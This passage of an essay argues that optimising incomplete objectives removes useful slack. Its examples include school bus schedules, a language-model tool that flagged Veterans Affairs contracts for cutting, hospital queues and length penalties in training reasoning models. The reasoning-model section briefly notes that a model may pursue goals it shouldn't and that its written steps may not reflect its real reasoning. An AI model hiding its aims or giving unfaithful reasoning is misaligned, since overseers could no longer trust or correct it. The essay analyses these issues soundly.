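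Suppose the four attributes start at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16, and the proxy is the sum of the first two. The total could rise as high as 20, at (5, 5, 5, 5), but maximizing the proxy leads to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), for a total of 14.14. By symmetry, any other pair gives the same total. Adding a third attribute to the proxy raises the final total to about 17.3, which is above the starting total. A longer list can therefore be good enough when the possible loss is limited, but under the conditions of Theorem 2, no incomplete list is good enough.

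Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this example as an instance of Theorem 2, but it can't show unlimited loss. Their model assumes that lowering an attribute always frees some of the resource. With a limit on squares, that holds only while the attribute is above zero, because lowering it below zero would use resources. The recommender's losses are therefore limited, as the daycare centre's are.

### Strong Goodhart and the tails of the error

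Once the scheduler passes the best combination, the centre gets worse as the score rises, which is an example of the strong version of Goodhart's law. Overfitting in machine learning is similar. A program trained for too long on one set of examples may keep improving on those examples while getting worse at handling new ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, asked when optimising a measure becomes harmful and when it merely becomes pointless. They write a measure *M* as the true goal *G* plus an error *ξ*:

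*M = G + ξ*

A city might score thousands of daycare centres by inspection and fund only those with the highest scores. A centre can get a very high score because it is very good or because the inspectors made a very large error in its favour. As the city becomes more selective, the quality of the centres it funds depends on the tails of the distributions of quality and error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare very quickly in a normal distribution, like that of people's heights, but stay fairly common in a power law, like the distribution of wealth.

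| True quality | Error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Quality keeps rising, though the score very slowly becomes less informative |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Quality rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Quality rises, then falls back to the average of all centres |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than quality | The score becomes an excellent guide |
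| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than quality | Among top scorers, higher scores go with lower quality |

It seems odd that higher scores could ever indicate worse centres if the errors have nothing to do with quality. The explanation is that a bad centre needs a larger error than a good one to clear the same bar, and under a power law larger errors also tend to overshoot by more. If true quality *g* is between 0 and 1, a centre that clears a high bar *m* has an expected score of

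*m + (m − g)/(β − 2)*

where a larger β makes big errors rarer. With a bar of 4 and a β of 5, the worst centres that clear the bar average 5.33, and the best average 5.

These errors can do damage even when the measure looks very good. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective it's safe to be. If the score and true quality have a correlation of 0.9, the city shouldn't be more selective than about the top half. At 0.99, it can go as far as the top 14 per cent. To pick the top 1 per cent safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. Few measures of anything people care about are that good. If quality itself follows a power law, though, the damage may begin only when selection is much stricter.

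Most of these results assume that errors are independent of quality, which limits the harm. With quality between 0 and 1 and power-law errors, extreme selection loses all its earlier gains, but the city does no worse than if it had picked centres at random. It can do worse than that only if the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the worst options have the thickest-tailed errors and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

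In the daycare case, the error clearly depends on the goal. The scheduler measures output, *x*, but the true value is output plus slack, *x + s*, so the error is *−s*. The more slack an option has, the more the measure undervalues it. Because output and slack compete for the same resources, a search for the highest score ends at options with no slack left.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose stated tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. They generated 100,000 random versions of the system and chose among them using a measure that underestimated this drift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, but the version that did best on it had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the most satisfying version scored 56,539. They say that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems.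 It does show that choosing by a measure that correlates strongly with satisfaction can still give a very poor result.

### What the argument requires

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies only when the robot faces a trade-off between output and slack. If the centre has unused resources, or the scheduler finds a way to do the paperwork in half the time, output can rise without cutting slack. If slack makes carers better at their jobs, cutting it lowers output. A system also can't remove what it doesn't control, so a scheduler with no access to the garden won't turn it into a car park.

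The pressure also has to continue. If the scheduler stopped at an output of 9, the centre would still be slightly better off than when it started. The legal staffing ratio in the original version of the example similarly limited cuts to the wage bill by preventing the scheduler from cutting a sixth carer. Most real systems stop at some point because they run out of time, computing power or permission.

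Finally, the theorem assumes that the proxy stays the same. Owners who notice that parents are unhappy can change the objective, which is one of the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study, but they may not notice in time, since the decline can appear late. The theorem also assumes one person with a single set of preferences. In practice, the people who choose the proxy may not be the ones who lose what it omits.

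### Boston's school buses

Boston's public schools ran into that last problem in 2017. Each of the city's school buses serves several schools, so the district staggers opening times at roughly 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* that such schedules are hard to design because assigning each school a time involves estimating the effect on transport costs and reconciling it with other aims. The three worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose team won the district's competition for better routes and start times.

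The district adopted the routing algorithm, which assigns pupils to stops, combines the stops into routes and allocates vehicles to the routes. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the district used it for two years running, cutting the bus fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017. This part of the project seems to have met little opposition.

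The start times fared very differently. The district had asked for a schedule in which fewer high schools began before 8 a.m., because teenagers need to sleep later, and fewer elementary schools finished after 4 p.m. It also wanted to accommodate pupils with special needs and reduce the cost of busing. By these standards the new schedule was excellent. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reported that the share of secondary pupils starting after 8 would have risen from 27 to over 94 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4 would have fallen from 33 to 15 per cent. District officials gave no figure for the savings at the time. An essay in The Regulatory Review puts the savings from the new routes and schedules together at up to $15 million a year, compared with a busing bill of $120 million in 2016.

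To achieve this, the plan changed the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools, and WBUR (2017) reported that some would open as early as 7:15. Michelle Wu, the city council president, counted 17 elementary schools facing a shift of two hours or more. Parents of young children would have had to collect them in the early afternoon or pay someone to look after them. In GBH's *Boston Public School Parents Unhappy About New Start Times* (2017), Paul Reville, a former state education secretary, said that whatever else a school is, "it is a daycare center". The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, pointed out that parents in low-wage jobs were the least able to rearrange their work around a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55.

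By a rough calculation, the omitted costs could have equalled the whole $15 million. One elementary school's after-school programme cost $325 a month per child, or $3,250 for ten months. At that price, new care for about 4,600 children would have cost their families $15 million. The true number of children could have been higher or lower, since many families already paid for care and others would have relied on grandparents. But the district did not have to include these costs in its accounts, because parents would have paid them.

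Families objected to what the plan was supposed to do, not to a bug in the algorithm, so this is a fairly pure case of an objective that omits slack. The omission was deliberate. According to The Regulatory Review, the district had considered "minimizing overall change in the system" as a goal and given priority to others. The standard defence of efficiency is that people should count slack among their goals, and the planners could have done so but decided against it. If they made a mistake, it was to underestimate how much families relied on their existing routines.

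Wu proposed a practical version of this defence, arguing that no school should face a change of more than an hour from one year to the next. A programmer could easily add that limit to the algorithm, and the district could then see how much extra spending and lost sleep it would cause. But she proposed it only after the plan had come out and parents had protested. A complete objective was possible in principle, but the district learned from the protests what was missing.

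Keeping the old schedule also harmed some pupils. Only 10 per cent of white elementary pupils started before 8, compared with 31 per cent of Black pupils and 27 per cent of Latino pupils, according to GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes For Elementary Students* (2017). The new plan would have made the groups more equal by raising the share in all three to just under half. Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew it on 22 December 2017. He wrote in a letter, printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the shifts had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended. The teachers' union welcomed the decision but noted that it was bad news for families who had looked forward to later high school starts. It is hard to say whether the plan would have left the city as a whole better or worse off.

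### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

The Boston software appears to have worked as designed, but a tool that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used in 2025 made many errors as well as leaving something out. President Trump had given federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran, brought in Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in healthcare or government. By his second day he had written a program that used a language model to decide which contracts the VA could do without. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and its results, and found that the program had marked more than 2,000 contracts as "MUNCHABLE".

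Some of the mistakes were technical errors unrelated to values. The program listed around 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were available in public databases. It read only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words, because Lavingia was using an older model that the VA already paid for. Lavingia acknowledged the errors in the dollar amounts and said VA staff later corrected them. A better model with access to the full contracts would probably have avoided most such mistakes.

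A more capable model might not have fixed the rest. Lavingia told the program to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, and the program applied this test to services that a hospital needs to care for anyone. It marked a contract for internet service as cancellable because the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", which is accurate. It gave a similar reason for marking another contract as cancellable, even though it described that contract as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing". The program counted this work as waste because the test didn't cover that kind of value.

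One contract is hard to classify as either an omission or an error. It paid for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The program extracted no information about the contract and, without evidence of direct clinical support, judged that it met the criteria for cancellation. Reading the document properly would have helped, since it describes the lifts as critical safety devices. But the program also treated missing evidence of value as evidence of waste, and any service whose usefulness is hard to document would do badly under that rule.

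Lavingia revised his instructions, so the proxy changed over time. But according to ProPublica, the only clarifications that addressed past errors were for cases where the program had marked too few contracts. He recalled that a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. Updating an objective protects what it omits only if someone is checking for losses as well as missed savings.

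The program judged contracts one at a time and then handed a list to other people, so it wasn't an optimiser of the kind in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Lavingia said nobody ended a contract without human review, and the VA said its own experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. The VA cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them on the program's list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in research into cancer treatments. This overlap doesn't establish that the program caused the cancellations. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

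The program also had no figure for how much spare time the VA's own employees had, yet it marked more than 500 contracts on the ground that they could easily do the work themselves. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that some of these services were cheaper to contract out, and that taking them over could draw staff away from patients. The VA had a hiring freeze at the time, and the administration was aiming to cut about 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 staff.

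## How spare capacity helps a system do its job

Even if employees at Veterans Affairs had enough free time to take over the contractors' work, filling all of that time might have slowed their other work. People whose work arrives unpredictably need some unused time to deal with it promptly, and in simple cases we can calculate how much.

### Why queues grow

Imagine a clinic with one nurse, who spends ten minutes on the average patient. Patients arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. Let *u* be her utilisation, the share of her time that she spends treating people. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average wait, counted in treatment times, is

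*W = u / (1 − u)*

| Utilisation | Average wait in treatment times | Average wait at this clinic | Time to clear an extra hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 40 minutes | 5 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 20 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 16 hours 30 minutes | 100 hours |

Keeping the nurse busy 95 per cent of the time instead of 80 lets her treat about a fifth more patients, but they wait almost five times as long.

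The formula comes from calculating the average number of patients in the clinic in two ways. First, a new patient must wait for everyone already there. In this model, a treatment under way has on average as long left to run as one that hasn't started, so *W* equals the average number of patients in the clinic. Second, that number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay. On average, *u* patients arrive during one treatment time, and each stays for *W + 1* treatment times, including their own treatment. So *W = u(W + 1)*, which rearranges to the formula above.

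The waiting comes from irregularity. If a patient arrived every ten and a half minutes and each took exactly ten minutes to treat, the nurse would be busy 95 per cent of the time and nobody would wait. With random arrivals, she may have nobody to treat for half an hour and then get four patients at once, and she can't use the idle half-hour to treat them. She can clear the backlog only with her spare capacity, because new patients keep arriving and take up a share *u* of her time. An extra hour of work therefore takes her *1/(1 − u)* hours to clear. At 95 per cent that is 20 hours, and another cluster of patients will probably arrive before then.

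A more general approximation, which the mathematician John Kingman published in 1961, multiplies the wait by

*(c₁² + c₂²) / 2*

Here *c₁* measures how irregular the arrivals are and *c₂* how irregular the treatment times are, each as a standard deviation divided by a mean. Both equal 1 in the simplest model. Halving them cuts the wait to a quarter, so people seeing a nurse at 95 per cent utilisation would wait 4.75 treatment times instead of 19. That is not much longer than the wait at 80 per cent utilisation with the original irregularity. A manager can therefore shorten waits by adding slack or making the work more regular, though if the work were perfectly regular, adding slack would not shorten them.

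Would a good optimiser keep any slack? It would if its objective included the cost of waiting. Suppose a repair desk gets 16 jobs an hour. Each job per hour of capacity costs £10 an hour, and each customer at the desk loses £10 worth of time an hour. With capacity for *m* jobs an hour, the average number of customers present is 16/(*m* − 16), so the total hourly cost is

*10m + 10 × 16/(m − 16)*

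The cost is lowest, at £240, when capacity *m* is 20 and the desk is 80 per cent busy. Cutting capacity to 17 saves £30 in wages but adds £120 in customers' time. In general, the best amount of spare capacity is √(*ah/k*), where *a* is the number of jobs an hour, *h* the hourly cost of a customer's time and *k* the hourly cost of each unit of capacity. A desk with four times as many customers needs only twice as much spare capacity, so it can run about 89 per cent busy. But if the objective leaves out customers' time, *h* is zero and the formula gives no spare capacity, so in this model the queue grows forever.

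High utilisation isn't always a problem, because some work can wait. In the daycare example, the scheduler raised the carers' utilisation to 1 by filling their spare hours with record-keeping, but a carer can put down a form when a child falls over. The work on the owner's original list still takes only 45 of the 60 carer-hours, so if all the paperwork can wait, the carers can respond to the children as if they were only 75 per cent busy. They lose that margin if someone starts to penalise late paperwork.

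### The operating room that hospital staff kept free

In 2002, surgeons at St John's Regional Health Center in Springfield, Missouri, had reserved nearly all the operating-room time for planned operations, according to Dempsey (2008), the hospital's former vice-president of surgical and emergency services. Urgent cases usually had to wait until about 5 p.m. or displace planned ones. Staff operated late into the night, and some patients stayed in intensive care because they were still waiting for surgery.

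Eugene Litvak, a professor of operations management, argued for separating planned and unplanned cases. A group of trauma surgeons agreed to give up their reserved time for a 30-day trial, on the promise of getting it back if the trial failed. From November 2002, the hospital kept one operating room for add-on cases, and nobody could book it before 6 a.m. on the day of surgery. Surgeons had to classify each case by urgency, from those needing the next available room to those that could wait up to 24 hours, and the head of surgery penalised anyone who got the priority wrong. Managers wanted the room in use no more than 60 per cent of the time.

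Operations between 7 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. rose by 5.1 per cent, while the need for operating rooms after 3 p.m. fell by 45 per cent. Overtime in the surgery department fell from almost 6 per cent to 2.3 per cent. Even the trauma surgeons earned 4.5 per cent more, because they could rely on the rest of their reserved time.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir made the case well known in their book *Scarcity*. In their version, as relayed by the scheduling software company DayBack, the hospital had 32 operating rooms and its surgical volume rose by 7 to 11 per cent. Dempsey counts 26 rooms in the main hospital and 8 for outpatients. Her growth figure of 5.1 per cent covers only part of the day, so the two growth figures may measure different things. In both accounts, the need for late surgery fell by nearly half.

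This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and Dempsey was working for the company PatientFlow Technology when she wrote about it, so she may have had an interest in the result. She also reports that surgical volume grew by 33 per cent over five years, but one room can't account for all of that growth. Still, the drop in late surgery is large, and queueing theory gives a good reason to expect it.

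The slack also took up little of the hospital's capacity. If the other 25 rooms in the main hospital had been completely full, keeping one at 60 per cent would have left overall utilisation at 98.5 per cent. The loss may have been even smaller, because a reserved room isn't necessarily in use. Before the trial, surgeons had probably reserved some of the spare time, so urgent patients couldn't use it.

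About a fifth of the hospital's operations were unplanned, so planners could be confident that some patients would need one, even though nobody knew which. A planner with the hospital's records and an objective that included delays could have worked out that keeping a room free for these operations was worthwhile. According to DayBack, staff had assumed that such a room would be a very inefficient use of space.

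St John's then spread planned operations more evenly across the week to reduce the irregularity itself. Dempsey writes that this increased inpatient capacity by 59 per cent without adding beds. Undark (2019) describes similar work by Litvak at another hospital, where waits for the operating room fell by around 30 per cent and overtime by 57 per cent in just over a year. That hospital also avoided a $100 million expansion. These results are weaker evidence for slack than the free room is, because they suggest that some hospitals need spare beds partly to absorb peaks that their own timetables create.

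### Steady shifts at the Gap

Many retailers try to schedule as few staff hours as possible, a practice known as lean scheduling. They also change employees' shifts from week to week to match expected customer numbers. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment at the clothing chain Gap that tested whether steadier schedules would hurt business.

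The experiment ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Nineteen stores received the new practices and nine served as controls. The researchers assigned 25 stores at random, but the other three had been in an earlier pilot and stayed in the treatment group. Managers in the treatment stores tried to standardise shift start and end times and to give each employee the same days and times each week. They offered a core group a loose guarantee of at least 20 hours a week. Employees could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Thirteen of the stores also received extra staff at times when the researchers expected this to raise sales.

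Williams and colleagues estimated that median sales rose by 7 per cent and that the 19 treatment stores took in an extra $2.9 million over 35 weeks. The extra staffing cost about $31,200. These figures make the scheme look more profitable than it was, because revenue isn't profit and managers also had to spend time on the changes. In *Doing Well by Doing Good*, Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) later analysed the stores by assigned group, whether or not their managers followed the plan. They found that sales rose by a smaller 3.3 per cent while labour fell by 1.8 per cent, which together made the stores 5.1 per cent more productive.

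Because labour fell, the gain can't have come from having more spare staff on hand to help customers. Slack increased mostly in the employees' lives. Knowing next week's shifts lets them arrange childcare or take a class, and being able to swap shifts helps when their plans change. Williams and colleagues think productivity probably rose because experienced sales staff were more likely to stay.

A store's flexibility can also use up its employees' slack. When a store puts someone on call for Saturday and cancels that morning, the store has had a useful option, but the employee had to keep the day free. The experiment doesn't show how ending this practice affects sales, because Gap had already stopped on-call shifts in every store, including the controls. Gap also made all its stores post schedules two weeks ahead.

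In the experiment, changes in customer traffic, the usual excuse for unstable shifts, explained only 30 per cent of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which sent inaccurate information about shipments, changed promotions at the last minute and arranged visits by executives. Some of the irregularity came from inside the organisation, as it did with the hospital's surgical timetable.

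Gap's scheduling software and budget controls help explain why the company hadn't already introduced steadier shifts, even though they paid well. The software filled the hours that the labour budget allowed, and managers in the experiment often had to override it. Managers who exceeded their hours could see their store highlighted in red in an email to the whole district, but no similar email reported customers who had left because they couldn't find anyone to help them. Marshall Fisher, a professor at the Wharton business school whom Williams and colleagues quote, argues that retailers can easily measure the wages they pay but not how much staff add to revenue, so they can persuade themselves that cutting payroll at the end of a quarter won't affect service.

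Good results didn't guarantee that Gap would keep the new scheduling practices either. When the experiment ended, the company shortened the notice period for schedules from two weeks to ten days, and HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that it hadn't committed to stable scheduling. Gap may have had good reasons, since Williams and colleagues warn that introducing the practices across the whole company might require new software.

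### Too little slack and too much

The nurse and the surgeons needed slack to do familiar work on time. Organisations may also need it to find better ways of working. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, surveyed 264 departments of two multinational corporations and found that those with a moderate amount of slack innovated more than those with very little or a great deal.

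They proposed that slack encourages people to experiment but weakens discipline over the projects they start. A simple model shows how these effects can produce the curve. Let *s* be slack on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the number of experiments is proportional to *s* while the share that anyone turns into something useful is 1 − *s*. The number of useful experiments is then proportional to

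*s(1 − s)*

Innovation is highest when slack is at one half. It falls to zero at both extremes, because a department with no slack tries nothing new and one with unlimited slack never finishes anything. Nohria and Gulati (1997) describe similar dangers, arguing that too little slack discourages any experiment whose success is uncertain and too much encourages complacency.

The evidence for the curve is weaker than the evidence from Gap. It's hard to tell from a survey whether slack causes innovation or successful departments get bigger budgets, and two corporations are a small sample. In later research on slack, risk-taking and innovation, some researchers found that slack helps and others that it hurts. It is plausible that an organisation can have too much or too little slack, but a manager can't use the survey to work out which side of the peak her own department is on.

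### Crossing a valley

Evolution offers a more precise account of why too little slack can prevent improvement. *Studies On Slack*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, begins on an imaginary planet full of eyeless animals. An eye needs three parts, which have to evolve in order through rare mutations. An animal with all three would outcompete everything else, but one or two parts are useless, and each part requires the animal to eat 1 per cent more food. If competition is intense, animals with the first part die out before any of their descendants can acquire the second. (Real eyes didn't have this problem, because biologists think that each stage was useful in itself.)

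We can estimate how much it would help to weaken competition. Suppose an animal with one part of an eye has 0.99 surviving offspring on average, while its eyeless rivals have 1. Its line will produce about 100 animals in total before it dies out, since 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100. If food becomes so plentiful that the disadvantage shrinks to a tenth of its size, the total rises to 1,000, and the line has ten times as many chances to acquire the second part. Lines with two parts also grow tenfold, from about 50 animals to 500. A complete eye is therefore roughly a hundred times as likely to appear.

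Competition becomes useful again once eyes appear. Without it, a few animals might drift into having eyes, but eyes wouldn't spread. Alexander concludes that evolution works best with some balance between the extremes. This might mean alternating between harsh and easy periods or keeping many populations mostly apart, rather than having moderate competition all the time.

Programmers deliberately use the same principle in a method called simulated annealing. A program looking for a short delivery route might make small changes and keep only those that shorten it, but it can get stuck on a mediocre route that no small change improves. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that makes the route longer by *d* miles, with probability

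*e*<sup>−*d/T*</sup>

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. When *T* is 5, the program accepts a change that adds five miles about 37 per cent of the time. When *T* is 1, it does so less than 1 per cent of the time. The programmer starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it, so the program explores widely at first and becomes strict later. Its objective is always the shortest route, and it often finds a shorter one because it accepted some longer ones along the way. This kind of slack is part of good optimisation.

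Alexander also applies the idea to people. A researcher with a promising three-part project may have nothing to publish after a year, while a colleague who writes fashionable papers has published five. If the university reviews jobs annually, it will favor the colleague, even if the project would have led to a major discovery. Tenure removes the pressure to publish quickly. He also suggests that Japanese tariffs gave Toyota time to develop better ways of making cars, and that relatively low American tariffs later let those cars compete abroad. The photocopier company Xerox could fund ambitious research while it had a monopoly. Its laboratory invented laser printing and the graphical interface, but Xerox wasn't the first to bring the personal computer to market.

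One reader of *Studies On Slack* pointed out a weakness in these comparisons. In evolution, slack lets random mutations accumulate, but in a university it goes to people who have their own plans. A selfish researcher with tenure might spend the time playing video games, and a selfish monopolist might buy a yacht. On this account, more slack helps science only if the scientist already wants to do it well. This seems right to me, and it may partly explain the mixed results of research on slack in companies.

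Unlike animals, people also have an alternative to slack, because they can raise money for a plan. An inventor who needs ten years and $10 million to develop fusion power can ask investors for the money and promise them a share of the profits. An animal can't get extra food now by planning to evolve eyes later. Evolution has no foresight, so it crosses a valley only when conditions let less fit animals survive. A planner could fund each step as an ordinary investment if the benefit on the other side is foreseeable, but may have to leave some resources uncommitted if it isn't.

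### Penalties on long reasoning

Some AI developers write a preference for economy directly into training. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. The steps help with difficult problems, but every extra token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) costs computing power and makes the user wait. Models can also go on checking an answer that they already have right. To discourage this, a developer can reward correct answers and subtract a penalty for length:

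*R = c − α × n/1,000*

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of tokens, and α is the penalty per thousand tokens. Another thousand tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than α.

An example with invented figures shows how the size of the penalty matters. Suppose a model can use 500, 5,000 or 10,000 tokens on each problem, and nine problems in ten are easy. On easy problems it is right 98 per cent of the time with 500 tokens and 98.5 per cent with 5,000, and using 10,000 doesn't improve on that. On hard problems it is right 10 per cent of the time with 500 tokens, 40 per cent with 5,000 and 55 per cent with 10,000. The table shows what the model would do if training found the length with the highest expected reward for each kind of problem.

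| α | Tokens on easy problems | Tokens on hard problems | Average tokens | Hard problems solved | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,500 | 55% | 94.2% |
| 0.02 | 500 | 10,000 | 1,450 | 55% | 93.7% |
| 0.04 | 500 | 5,000 | 950 | 40% | 92.2% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 10% | 89.2% |

The smallest penalty removes 74 per cent of the tokens and lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so most of the original length added almost nothing. The largest penalty removes another 950 tokens per problem on average but leaves the model almost unable to solve hard problems. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a fall of 4.5 points between these two settings and miss the 45-point fall on hard problems.

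How much of a model's reasoning is wasted depends on the model and on the problems people give it. Developers can estimate the waste by cutting the reasoning short at various points and checking how often the answer changes. They need to test easy and hard problems separately, because an average can hide a loss on the hard ones. They also need to include problems as hard as the ones users will bring, or useful reasoning will look like padding.

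A developer could also penalise only correct answers, and only for being longer than other correct answers to the same problem. If the penalty is always smaller than the reward for being correct, a long correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one. Long solutions to hard problems are also no longer compared with short solutions to easy ones. This protects difficult reasoning better than a flat length penalty does, but it still scores a lucky shortcut above a longer, carefully checked answer when both are correct.

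Apart from accuracy, some of the length may be worth keeping because people can check the written steps for mistakes or signs that a model is pursuing something it shouldn't, although the steps may not fully reflect how it reached its answer. Clear explanation is an omitted attribute here, like the unhurried time at the daycare centre. The reward formula doesn't reward explanations that help a reader but don't change the answer, so a strong enough penalty will tend to remove them.

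### Efficiency over a longer horizon

Grace would probably say that none of these cases counts against efficiency. In the discussion of her post on why efficiency is unpopular, she suggested that the benefits of slack can be described as efficiency if someone is optimising for the right goals. A person with many tasks may do better overall with spare time between them. Someone who isn't sure of the ultimate goals could include slack as an instrumental goal. A baker could try to make as many cookies as possible while spending half the time on other things and keeping a spare bag of each ingredient.

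A planner at the repair desk can calculate how much room to leave by comparing the cost of extra capacity with the harm from waiting. The hospital could do the same by forecasting the flow of urgent cases, and so can a developer setting a length penalty, if they have tested the model on the right problems. In each case, slack has a measurable benefit, and a system that removed it would do its job badly.

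Useful spare capacity can look wasteful when someone judges the results over too short a period. Suppose a hospital's reserve of equipment costs £1 million a year and would prevent a £30 million loss in an emergency that has a one in twenty chance of happening each year. The expected benefit is £1.5 million a year, so the hospital should keep the reserve. But a manager who sells it will show a £1 million saving in about nineteen years out of twenty. Even over five years, there is a 77 per cent chance of no emergency. If the hospital promotes managers on their annual results, it will usually promote the ones who cut the reserve, even though everyone agrees that the hospital should last for decades.

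A computer system can make the same mistake even though it isn't seeking a promotion. If its designers train it on five years of records that contain no emergency, those records will show a reserve that cost money every year and was never used. Telling the system to maximise efficiency over fifty years won't help if its model of the next fifty years comes entirely from those five. Alexander imagines a similar problem among animals. Once an eon, a solar flare kills every animal without a shield. Shields raise an animal's food needs by only 1 per cent, but between flares the unshielded animals outcompete the shielded ones, so hardly any shielded animals remain when the next flare arrives.

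In both examples, someone looking back could correctly call the loss of the reserve or the shields inefficient, but that doesn't help a planner who has only the records from the quiet years. The planner needs a reason to keep slack that doesn't depend on having seen the shock before.

Grace suggested making slack an instrumental goal, which would let a planner set a reserve without knowing exactly what it is for. She also saw problems with this. If the baker only has to stay away from the cookie cutters, she might spend her free time planning how to make more cookies, which may not be the kind of slack anyone wanted. And if something goes wrong with the cookies, she should be able to use all of her time to fix it, which she couldn't do under a fixed rule that she must be idle for half the day.

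The hospital in Missouri made its spare room useful by reserving it for urgent cases. But its managers knew what kind of surprise to expect and could check within 30 days whether the room helped. Slack for less familiar surprises has to be more general, such as cash or staff who can do several jobs. This kind of slack is harder to defend at budget time, because a planner can't point to the cases it will be used for.

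## Goods that cannot be had efficiently

A hospital needs an emergency reserve only because emergencies happen, but the children at the daycare centre want to hear a second story whether or not anything goes wrong. A defender of efficiency can accommodate the story by adding it to the list of tasks. That is harder when people value something partly for the slowness, expense or difficulty that an efficient method would remove.

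### Games

Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, started from the idea that people at work look for the most efficient means to their goal, while people playing games deliberately choose less efficient ones. Golfers, for example, use a club to hit a ball toward a hole several hundred yards away, although putting it there by hand would be more efficient.

Suits then objected to his own idea. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole in as few strokes as possible, and dropping it in by hand doesn't achieve that. Golfers pursue this goal as efficiently as they can, so on this account golf looks like any other job.

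His answer was that players have several goals at once. They want a certain result, such as the ball being in the hole. They want to win, which means achieving that result within the rules, and they want to play, which means trying to win. Carrying the ball is the most efficient way to get it into the hole, but it makes winning and playing impossible. Players accept the rule against it just so that they can play.

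In a later book, Suits summed up game-playing as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas use a farmer to show why the attempt has to be voluntary. He harvests his field by hand because he can't afford the machine he would much rather have, so he isn't playing. Suits imagined being in a labyrinth when a friend arrives in a helicopter. Someone who just wants to get out will accept a lift, but someone who is there to solve the labyrinth will refuse. An assistant that couldn't tell these two people apart would keep offering the second one help he doesn't want.

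Armstrong illustrates the same mistake with a program that works out perfect play and guarantees its owner's victory, which would be boring. Suits imagined a golf ball with a homing device that scores a hole in one every time. Obstacles can also be too hard, as in a race where nobody can reach the finish line without leaving the track, so game designers have to find a level in between. Hurka and Tasioulas think difficulty is a large part of what makes good games worth playing, because reaching a goal is an achievement only when it is hard.

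### Leisure

The German philosopher Josef Pieper argued in *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* (1948) that a break taken to gather strength for more work is still part of work. Leisure may refresh people, but he thought anyone who wanted it only for that reason would miss what it had to offer. He compared it to bedtime prayers, which may help people sleep, though no believer would think of them as a sleeping aid.

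Suppose the daycare scheduler gives each carer a half-hour break because rested carers make fewer mistakes. The break is half an hour because more rest would cost more in wages than it saved in mistakes. If a pill could restore a carer in one minute, the scheduler would cut the break to one minute. Each carer would lose 29 minutes of sitting in the garden, and the scheduler would record the change as a pure gain.

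Pieper's claim is more convincing about the person resting than about whoever arranged the rest. A carer can spend a scheduled break thinking about her holiday, and she may not care why the rota has a gap in it. But if the scheduler also managed the break, it might recommend a ten-minute walk as more restorative than gossip and record which she chose, and recovering would become another of her tasks.

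### Gifts and ceremonies

A gift can show that the giver is sincere because it cost something. Suppose two people each bring a present after a quarrel. One wants to keep the friendship, which is worth £1,000 to him. The other wants a favour next week, which is worth £200. Both would pay £50 for a present, so a £50 present wouldn't help the recipient tell them apart. Only the sincere one would pay £300. If a shopping assistant finds him the £300 present for £50 and the recipient hears about it, she gets the same object but can no longer tell from it whether he is sincere.

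A defender of efficiency could point out that the giver has to part with the £300 but doesn't have to waste it. He could donate it to a charity his friend cares about, which would show as much and also do some good. This is harder to do with time, because somebody who spends the afternoon with a sick friend can't also give that afternoon to someone else.

Proof is not the only reason people put time and effort into such things. Mourners at a funeral seldom doubt one another's grief, but they still give up a morning to walk slowly behind a coffin that a van could carry the same distance in ten minutes. A faster procession would shorten what they came to do, while a better car park would save them some trouble without taking anything away.

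### A life spent entirely on doing good

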